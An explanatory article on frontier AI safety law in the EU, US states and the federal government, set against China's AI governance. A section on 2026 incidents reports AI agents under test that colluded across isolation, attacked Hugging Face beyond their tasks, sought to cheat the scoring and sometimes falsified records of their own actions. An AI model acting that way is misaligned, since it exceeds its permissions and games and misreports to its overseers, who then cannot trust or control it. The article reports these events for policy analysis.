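# Frontier AI safety rules in the EU and US states after 2025, and the idea of a single Western position

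## The claim that China and the West traded places on AI safety

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or by acting in ways its makers did not intend. Since 2023 governments have paid particular attention to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, which a handful of companies build at great expense. Governments fear that one of these models could help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a large cyberattack, or escape the control of the company that runs it.

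From 2025 the US federal government dropped the language of AI safety and tried to stop American states from regulating AI. Over the same period the European Union, California and New York adopted rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models, and Illinois and other states followed. China, meanwhile, offered to host and organise international talks on governing AI. Some commentators summarise these events by saying that after 2024 China took up AI safety as a theme while the West dropped it. This reversal claim treats "the West" as if it held a single position.

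### Who makes the claim, and who disputes it

In its strongest form, the claim is that Western governments organized the meetings on dangerous AI in 2023 and China attended as a guest. By 2026, according to this account, the US government had lost interest, China was organizing its own meetings, and a country that wanted international rules on AI had to look to China for them.

*Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026), an August feature about the World AI Conference in Shanghai, comes close to saying that China and the West traded places on AI safety. It says America's about-face under President Trump "has left a void of conscience" that China "was happy to fill". In July, Ruwitch (2026) covered the same conference for the American broadcaster NPR in *Who should regulate global AI?* and interviewed Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America. Sacks said that the US "has created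 a void in global leadership". She also called the event a "propaganda win" for China, which is a comment on influence rather than on whether anyone's AI is safer as a result.

Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, an organisation that follows AI safety in China, supports the Chinese half of the claim. In *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S*, he argued against a view he hears often in American policy circles, that the US cannot risk caring about safety because China does not care about it. Thorbecke (2026) was more guarded in *The AI arms race has a new front*, a Bloomberg column of 1 December 2026, writing that safety is "becoming harder for China's AI industry to treat as a sideshow". If that is right, much of the industry treated it as one until recently.

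Kendra Schaefer, a technology analyst at the consultancy Trivium China, disputes the simple version of this claim. She tests it against a proposal from September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called on US developers to slow the pace of frontier AI. Both Washington and Beijing rejected the proposal, as Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* recounts, and the state-run *China Daily* dismissed it as a "self-serving bid for profit". Schaefer thinks that China takes AI risk seriously but rejects the premise that its own progress is the problem. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) describes much the same deadlock from the American side. Trump warned that regulation would help China, and his adviser David Sacks said that China had "already rejected" a slowdown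 and that nobody could verify a Chinese promise anyway. If the two governments had traded positions, one of them should have welcomed Amodei's proposal.

### From Bletchley to Paris

Accounts of this reversal usually start with the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in England on 1–2 November 2023. The meeting dealt only with AI safety. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attendance was capped at 100 people from 30 countries, and the closing declaration had 29 signatories. China was one of them. In *AI Safety Summit Puts U.S.-China Relations in the Spotlight*, Henshall (2023) called China's involvement significant but doubted how far it would extend to cooperation with the US.

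At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU promised to set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that study and test advanced models. China attended but did not make that pledge, according to EPC's *The Paris Summit*, though two Chinese companies joined other developers in promising to identify and prevent risks from their models. Measured by government commitments, the West was well ahead in mid-2024.

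France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10–11 February 2025, inviting more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, and took "safety" out of the title. In the summit's best-remembered speech, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He also made an argument that accounts of the speech tend to skip, though it appears in Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He said that the companies asking most loudly for regulation are often the ones already on top, and that governments should ask whether a safety rule serves the public or the incumbent. Someone could distrust particular safety rules for this reason and still worry a good deal about the risks. The two EU laws he attacked, the Digital Services Act and the General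 Data Protection Regulation, deal with online content and personal data and have little to do with catastrophic risk. Near the end he added that "this doesn't mean, of course, that all concerns about safety go out the window".

Sixty-one countries and regional blocs, including China, signed the Paris declaration, while the US and the UK refused. The reversal claim began with this split, which is weaker evidence than it looks because the declaration had little to do with safety. It dealt with access to AI for poorer countries, jobs, the environment and international cooperation. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, urged governments *not* to sign because it considered the text vague and unambitious. The US and the UK also had different motives for refusing. The US reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to diversity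 and the environment. The UK wanted the text to say more about danger, complaining, in words quoted by CSIS, that it did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* likewise gives national security and global governance as the British reasons.

European leaders changed their tone too. President Macron described a European model of AI built on intellectual property, creativity and the protection of children, and left out the EU's older language of safety and trustworthiness. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said that leadership in AI was still "up for grabs" and announced a plan to raise €200 billion in investment. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, called the whole event a pivot to "boosterism". DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation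 and competition over trust and safety* (2025) said that the new leaderships in Washington and Brussels had changed the policy world, and that leaders elsewhere, "including in China", were "squarely focused on harnessing AI for domestic growth". On that reading, the governments in Paris all moved in the same direction rather than trading places, and Vance was the bluntest about it.

### China's side of the exchange

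China made its bid for leadership five months later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, when the government proposed a Global AI Governance Action Plan and a world organisation for cooperation on AI. According to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*, the ministers there talked mainly about closing the gap in AI between rich and poor countries; risk and controllability stayed on the agenda, as in 2024, but the official summary did not emphasise them. A year later the World AI Cooperation Organization opened with 29 founding members, including Russia and Brazil but not the US. Xi Jinping attended that year's conference, his first in person, and Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, ranked his speech among his most significant public interventions on AI. Others saw a contest for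 influence, including Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), who described in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* a diplomatic "offensive" already under way at the United Nations in May.

China was already regulating AI at home before 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) counts over half a dozen binding national regulations and says that for four years China has had the "most extensive and burdensome" AI rules in the world. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examined a Chinese standard that requires developers to test their systems against at least 2,000 questions, refreshed monthly, and concluded that the process puts the regime's political security first. VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation* notes that Beijing does count cyberattacks and loss of human control as safety problems, alongside politically sensitive content.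 New guidelines in October 2026 called for risk-warning and emergency-response systems for AI but left agencies to write the actual duties. China also announced its own counterpart to the Western safety institutes around the time of the Paris summit. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that the government backed it mostly to take part in international discussions, and that the government's immediate priority remained economic growth. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from an American research institute that wants far stricter limits on AI, takes a more hopeful view of the same record.

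### Speeches, institutions and law

Much of the disagreement comes from conflating three meanings of "emphasis on safety": what leaders say, what public institutions do with their staff and budgets (such as testing models before release), and what the law requires companies to do under threat of a penalty. After 2024, these three did not change together.

Vance's speech is evidence of what leaders say. It repealed nothing, and Ruwitch reported that by July 2026 the administration, which had come in promising a hands-off policy, had begun to vet advanced models for cybersecurity risks. The UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute within days of the Paris summit, but this too is closer to speech than to work, since the new name alone doesn't show what the staff went on to do. The reversal claim is weakest on law. Just before the passage about the void, *Who Gets to Write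 the Rules on AI?* mentions that California, Illinois and New York have passed laws requiring top AI developers to disclose how they test for "catastrophic risks". With three such laws in place, the country can have left a void only if "America" in that passage means the president and his administration.

The evidence for the claim comes largely from summits, speeches and signatures. It has some value, because what a head of government says affects which laws get proposed, and international agreements need governments that want them. But a company deciding whether it may release a model has to look at the law, and much of the relevant law comes from the EU, California and New York.

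### What the laws regulate

A law on frontier models first has to say which models it covers, and lawmakers cannot easily write "the dangerous ones" into a statute. They use training compute instead: the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers perform in training the model, usually abbreviated FLOP. For the language models behind today's chatbots a standard approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

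where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The 6 arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training procedure corrects it. A model with a trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, therefore needs about 10^26 operations.

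That figure is also the threshold in the US state laws, which define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk" and puts extra duties on its provider. The state laws reserve their heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

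Training compute is a useful measure because a developer can calculate it from the training plan before the model exists. It is still a rough proxy for capability. Better methods and data let a later model match an older one with far fewer operations, and the count excludes the computing used in running the model for users. A fixed threshold will therefore miss some capable models and, as computing gets cheaper, include some that are no longer unusually capable.

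The main duty of a developer above the threshold is to have a safety framework, a written account of how it identifies severe risks from its models, how it tests for them, and what it does when a test comes out badly. Several companies wrote such frameworks voluntarily before any law required one. Under the new laws, a company that ignores its own framework can face a regulator as well as bad publicity.

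These rules all regulate the *development* of models and apply to the companies that train them. Most laws about AI regulate its *use*, for example by requiring employers to make certain checks before software screens job applicants, or by banning the publication of faked intimate images. The AI Act contains both kinds of rule. The difference matters for who governs AI because a developer trains a model once and then sells access to it nearly everywhere. A state law on hiring software affects hiring in that state, but a state law on how companies handle catastrophic risk can affect a model that people use all over the world. This is why three state legislatures are relevant to a comparison of China and the West.

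American states can regulate AI without federal permission because the US Constitution gives Congress a list of powers and leaves the rest to the states, including a general power to protect their residents' health and safety. Congress can regulate AI too, under its power over interstate commerce, and a valid federal statute overrides any state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call preemption. Courts can also strike down a state law that discriminates against businesses from other states or burdens trade between states too heavily. A president cannot cancel a state law without an act of Congress or some other legal authority.

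### The incidents of 2026

The risks that these laws describe became less hypothetical in July 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest outside account. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reports that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and planned together. About 700 of them joined the attack, despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents falsified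 part of the record of their own actions, always on a small scale. METR acknowledges that its investigation was limited. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, relied on AI tools they call "often-unreliable", and gave OpenAI the right to redact non-public information, though they say that nothing important to their conclusions was removed without a note. OpenAI also published a report, but METR did not check its claims. Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed similar cases. By then both California and the EU had laws on frontier models, which neither had at the time of Bletchley, and officials in both places responded.

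## How far the US federal government retreated

The federal government had no statute on frontier models when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and it still had none at the beginning of December 2026. Until January 2025 it had an executive order, which is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. Such an order can bind a company only where Congress has already given the president some power over companies, and the next president can revoke it, as Trump did on his first day in office.

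The retreat that followed was greater in what officials said than in what the government did. Federal testers continued much the same work under new names, and from the spring of 2026 the White House took a closer interest in unreleased models than Biden's had. Companies can refuse almost all of this without penalty, though.

### What Trump revoked

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. Most of it assigned tasks to federal agencies. AGORA, a public database of AI policy, lists the order as *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* and classes it as applying mainly to the government.

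One part of Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did bind companies. It relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. A developer training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training and how it protected the process from attack. It also had to report who held the model's weights (its trained parameters), how it guarded them, and how the model had done in red-team tests, in which people try to get dangerous behaviour out of it. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of the largest computing clusters had to report their location and computing power. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making developers report every quarter, but it had not finished the rule when Biden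 left office.

These duties lapsed with the order on 20 January 2025, and no federal rule has replaced them. The government lost a legal right to information. This loss was real, but smaller than talk of dismantled safety rules might suggest, because Biden's order never set a standard that a model had to pass and gave no official the power to stop a release. The order's compute threshold survives in the state laws.

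Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. He told agencies to review everything they had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with a new policy of American dominance in AI. He also asked his advisers for an action plan within 180 days. The order binds only agencies and places no requirements on developers.

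### The testing centre

Biden's administration had also set up the US AI Safety Institute at the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its staff tested models and wrote guidance, but could not require companies to submit models for testing or act on the results.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said in a statement quoted in FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, although the standards had always been voluntary. FedScoop judged that the body's main role was "more or less the same". It would still test models for dangerous capabilities, negotiate voluntary agreements with companies and serve as industry's point of contact in government.

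The centre's emphasis did change. The Commerce Department also told it to compare American AI with that of adversaries and to resist foreign regulation that it thought burdensome to American companies. According to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026), the centre describes its subject as "demonstrable risks", which include help with chemical or biological weapons. That phrase makes it easier to set aside dangers that nobody has yet demonstrated, and in June 2025 the most obvious of these was loss of human control.

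The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, still supported testing. It recommended that CAISI work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, that agencies recruit AI researchers for these evaluations, and that the government look for security flaws in adversaries' models. It also recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its voluntary guide to managing AI risk. The administration thus kept weapons and hacking as concerns but dropped the subjects it regarded as political. The plan consists of recommendations to agencies, so none of this was binding.

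One recommendation led NIST to rename the AI Safety Consortium the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium in 2026. The consortium was a group of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations that advised the institute. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that two of the renamed consortium's six working groups deal with chemical and biological security and with "risks and impacts". The effect of the renaming on the consortium's work is hard to judge because NIST had never published a record of its meetings or results.

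CAISI's published evaluations show a clearer shift. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI's best-known evaluation of 2025 covered models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, which it judged to lag behind American ones in performance and security. CAISI continued to test American models under the voluntary agreements, but it published more about the faults of Chinese ones.

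### After Claude Mythos Preview

The administration's attitude to unreleased models changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected partners. Anthropic considered the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. The model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

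On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI to test their models before release. Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026), drawing on AFP, presents Mythos as the apparent trigger and notes press reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) was already testing it. ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's "AI czar", had left in March, and that White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had taken over much of the policy. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar agreements in 2024. The centre therefore had agreements with five developers, compared with two for Biden's institute, and all five developers were free to stop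 cooperating.

An executive order came next. Officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on an early draft that would have made testing before release mandatory, Tom's Hardware reports. By late May the White House had a voluntary version ready and had invited chief executives to the signing, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). Trump called off the signing. He worried that the order would make American companies lose their lead over China, and the version he eventually signed cut the government's time with each model from 90 days to 30, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

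The final text is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409 of 2 June. Agencies first build a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the NSA decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days, and the two then choose together which "trusted partners" get the model early. Under the order's wording, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model "to other trusted partners", so the government would see it ahead of even a restricted preview. Much of the press described the 30 days as running before public release.

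The order also states that nothing in this part of it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer that ignores the procedure breaks no rule. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) nevertheless treats the order as a sharp change of direction, and it was one for an administration that had promised not to interfere.

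The definition of a covered model depends on cyber capability alone, so it would exclude a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. In August the administration narrowed the scheme further by limiting it to closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's own service. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) reports that Trump's advisers told the companies at a meeting on 4 August that they would not test open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, for the time being. The exemption is strange because a developer can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous but cannot recall an open one.

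Outsiders cannot check how well the testing process works. The administration finished the framework by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but declined to publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to release results or say who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, voluntarily disclosed in September that his company had submitted its Astra model, and he called the process "productive".

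Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that such evaluations are meant to give outsiders a second opinion on a developer's claims, which a secret evaluation cannot do. The commentary accepts that some test details must stay classified, but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model. Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the framework by early September. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* is less concerned. It argues that the secrecy conceals little because no one yet knows how to certify a model as safe, and that the framework's real purpose is to give the government early knowledge of what is coming. If that is right, the framework is closer to intelligence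 gathering than to safety regulation.

### The order that took two models offline

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order disclaiming any power of preclearance, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by putting export controls on them. Fable was the public version, with extra safeguards. According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), the government acted after Amazon reported a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards that would give users Mythos's capabilities. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was simple and that other companies' public models had similar weaknesses.

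Under US export law, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States. The order therefore required Anthropic to suspend all use by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. A company that serves the general public cannot easily sort its customers by nationality, and Anthropic switched both models off for its customers.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls altogether. Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for and deal with security risks in the models, to work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls the episode the first major use of export-control law against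 AI models rather than chips. Announcing the release, Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. That phrase fairly describes preclearance, which the June order's disclaimer had not ruled out, because the disclaimer covered only that order's own testing scheme, not older powers such as export law.

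The White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed, although no published legal order required it to. Altman said afterwards that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said the result is a system of "soft compliance", in which companies take part voluntarily until the White House decides that a model threatens national security, after which they cannot refuse. The events of June support her view, but they include only one binding order and one request.

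A less flattering explanation for these interventions is the government's dispute with Anthropic. Shortly before Mythos Preview appeared, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, quoted in Tom's Hardware, warned that if the government helped choose early users, it could use that power against companies in conflict with the administration. Financial Express links the export restrictions to the Pentagon dispute, while Gold attributes them to the jailbreak. Five Democratic senators asked the White House to explain its grounds. If a published rule had set a threshold, outsiders could at least have checked whether Fable 5 had crossed it.

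### Guardrails, self-policing and "super intelligence"

Trump's own statements reflected little of this. In September 2026 he posted that the only "guardrails" AI needs are a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", the Associated Press (2026) reported. He had called fears about AI a "hoax", according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026), and he told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" by the companies. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* adds that he ruled out federal regulation even though some industry leaders had asked for it. One of them, OpenAI, had called in June for mandatory testing by CAISI and independent audits. The Decoder suspects commercial motives as well as sincere ones, since large companies can afford such tests more easily than small ones.

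On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its four commitments, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, concern how a company checks itself:

1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and use, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking into systems "in unintended ways".
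2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from both the team and the auditor.

The accord is broader than the June order, which looked only at cyber capability, and its clause about unintended hacking directly addresses the summer's incidents. It is also weaker than it sounds. *US AI accord* (Kumari) points out that it names no common auditor and sets no testing method. The signatories undertake to work out standards among themselves. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The signatories acknowledge that "it may make sense to codify these steps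 into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

The accord could gain some legal force indirectly, because federal law forbids companies to deceive the public. A developer that advertised independent audits but skipped them might break that law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, and on 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency had opened an industry-wide probe of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can compel companies to produce documents and answer questions, so the probe is one of the few federal actions of 2026 that could oblige a developer to do anything. It may end without a case, and it sets no safety standard.

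Despite Trump's dismissal of international guardrails, his administration agreed with China on a channel between the two governments for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. The US announced both on 25 September, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping. The US calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and China calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither the channel nor the dialogue puts any duty on developers.

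The American name reflects one of Trump's enthusiasms. On the day of the accord, he signed Executive Order 14434, which directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" wherever the law permits. The order requires no change to existing regulations, contracts or grants, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The Marine Corps told its personnel that the new term covers the same technologies as the old one and that the rules on security, privacy and responsible use are unchanged, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

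CAISI was renamed a second time, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The two renamings reveal less about the centre's work than its resources and leadership, neither of which is impressive. The Associated Press puts its budget at about $10 million a year. Chris Fall became director in April 2026 and resigned three months later without a public explanation, leaving Arvind Raman as acting director. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Trump's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the planned move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. It would bring the testers closer to the people who decide what to do about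 a dangerous model, but would also somewhat reduce their distance from politics.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and its members include Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC, which is investigating the companies. It has 120 days to report on AI risks, standards for advanced models and the possible harm of excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. It can recommend rules but not make them, and El Cronista found no sign that it would enforce the accord. Clayton summed up the danger by saying that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026).

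### Retreat or change of vocabulary

Those who consider the retreat nearly total point to the change in legal requirements. In January 2025, every developer above a known threshold had to report its safety tests to the government. Almost two years later, no developer has to, even though models have become far more capable and some have attacked real companies. The replacements are an action plan, a secret and voluntary testing scheme, and an accord. Companies wrote much of the accord themselves, promising to settle its standards later. Trump also tried to stop the states from filling the gap. On this view, there are too few federal testers to alter that conclusion, and their findings never have to be made public.

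Those who think mainly the vocabulary changed, from "safety" to "security", can point out that Biden's order required little. It made developers report but left government testing voluntary. The testing continued under Trump, with more developers taking part, and it covered dangers that had also worried Biden's officials. Trump's Commerce Department also took a model off the market, which Biden never did, within two weeks of the order that supposedly ruled out licensing. If "safety" means stopping a company from releasing something dangerous, the Trump administration, which disliked the word, went further than Biden's.

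The second case is right about the institutions. CAISI dropped "safety" from its name but kept its main job, and the May 2026 agreements gave it access to more companies' models. But security is narrower than safety, which affects what the government looks for. The June order's criteria for which models matter leave out biological risk and loss of control. The accord partly restores both in the form of promises.

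The first case is stronger on law, with one large qualification. The administration gave up a reporting duty that applied equally to every developer above a threshold and that developers could read in advance. In 2026 it instead used a power to act against one company at a time, without having to explain its grounds. Trump's post about guardrails describes this arrangement quite accurately. The power is more drastic than anything in Biden's order, but it is a poor substitute for a reporting duty because officials can act only on what they happen to know, such as the tip from Amazon that they acted on in June.

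The federal government retreated substantially in law from January 2025 but modestly in its testing work, and the retreat was partly over by the summer of 2026. The government dropped the language of safety, and for about a year it more or less stopped intervening on dangerous models.

The administration may restore some of what it revoked. According to press reports summarised by Hindustan Times, Clayton's force is chartered to consider whether the law should require AI companies to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get round their safeguards. Such a law would bring back a reporting duty, though for incidents rather than the tests that developers once had to report. The force's findings are due in early 2027, soon after the Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. The Democrats won their majorities in November, according to *November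 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and members of both parties in the House have since formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation.

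## What the EU Code of Practice requires of frontier developers

The EU imposed binding duties on frontier developers while the US federal government was replacing its one reporting duty for much the same companies with voluntary schemes. Since 2 August 2025 the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has required developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce their risks, secure them and report serious incidents. The Act states these duties in a few sentences. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a much longer document that companies can choose whether to sign, sets out procedures for meeting them.

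### From the Act to the Code

The European Commission's *Article 51* places a general-purpose model in the Act's "systemic risk" category if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent to a model that does. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters crosses that threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

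A developer (a "provider" in the Act) must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so the notice may be due before training has finished. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider may argue in the same notice that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. For example, if the model was trained inefficiently, the provider might use benchmark results to show that it lags well behind the leading models.

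The provider has to make that case, and its duties continue while the Commission considers it. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when it tells the provider. If it rejects the argument, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold (European Commission, *General FAQ*). Under the Commission's interpretation of the Act, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider cannot escape the category by pointing to its safeguards. The duties are meant to establish whether those safeguards are good enough.

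Two other rules make it harder for providers to leave the category. Publishing a model's weights exempts a provider from some of the Act's duties on ordinary general-purpose models, but not from its duties on models with systemic risk. A company that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider, but in the Commission's view only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original.

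The duties themselves are in the EU AI Act's *Article 55*. A provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming);
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay";
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

Article 55 doesn't specify which dangers to test for, how much risk is too much, or how many days amount to undue delay. The Act leaves those details to codes of practice and, eventually, to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Providers that refuse to sign the Code therefore have the same duties under the Act as those that sign, but can't rely on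 the Code to show that they meet them.

Signing the Code does not prove compliance. The Commission promised signatories more legal certainty, but the law firm Crowell & Moring told its clients in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* (2025) that the Code "does not provide legal certainty". Both are right in a way, because a signatory knows what evidence the Commission expects but has no guarantee that the Commission will find it sufficient. Only a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption of compliance, although some commentary attributes the same effect to the Code.

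On 1 August 2025 the Commission endorsed the Code in an opinion that it meets the requirements of the Act, as CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports. The original EU AI Act also allowed the Commission to approve a code and give it "general validity" across the Union. The EU AI Act's *Article 56*, as amended in 2026 by the Digital Omnibus, no longer contains that provision, so the Commission has lost the most obvious way to extend the Code to companies that decline to sign.

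The AI Office promised that for the first year it would treat signatories that fell short of the code as acting in good faith. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, and providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### The framework and the four risks

The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter deals with catastrophic risk, and it applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. That chapter sets out ten commitments, each divided into more detailed measures (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025).

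Commitment 1 requires a safety framework. The company must define tiers of risk, describe the safeguards each tier calls for, and estimate when it will build a model that passes the highest tier it has reached so far. It must also say whether outsiders, including governments, influence its decisions to go ahead. The framework must be ready within four weeks of the company's notice to the Commission and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy. Every twelve months, or sooner if something goes badly wrong, the company must review whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it.

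Under Commitment 2 the company identifies the risks of a particular model. Every signatory must assess four of them:

1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, including any help that makes such weapons much easier to obtain or much more destructive.
2. Loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
3. Cyber offence, meaning large-scale and sophisticated attacks, especially on critical systems.
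4. Harmful manipulation, in which a model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The Code's definition of loss of control covers models that deceive their overseers, seek power or improve themselves. The definition applies even if no one has seen a model escape, whereas the US testing centre focuses on "demonstrable risks".

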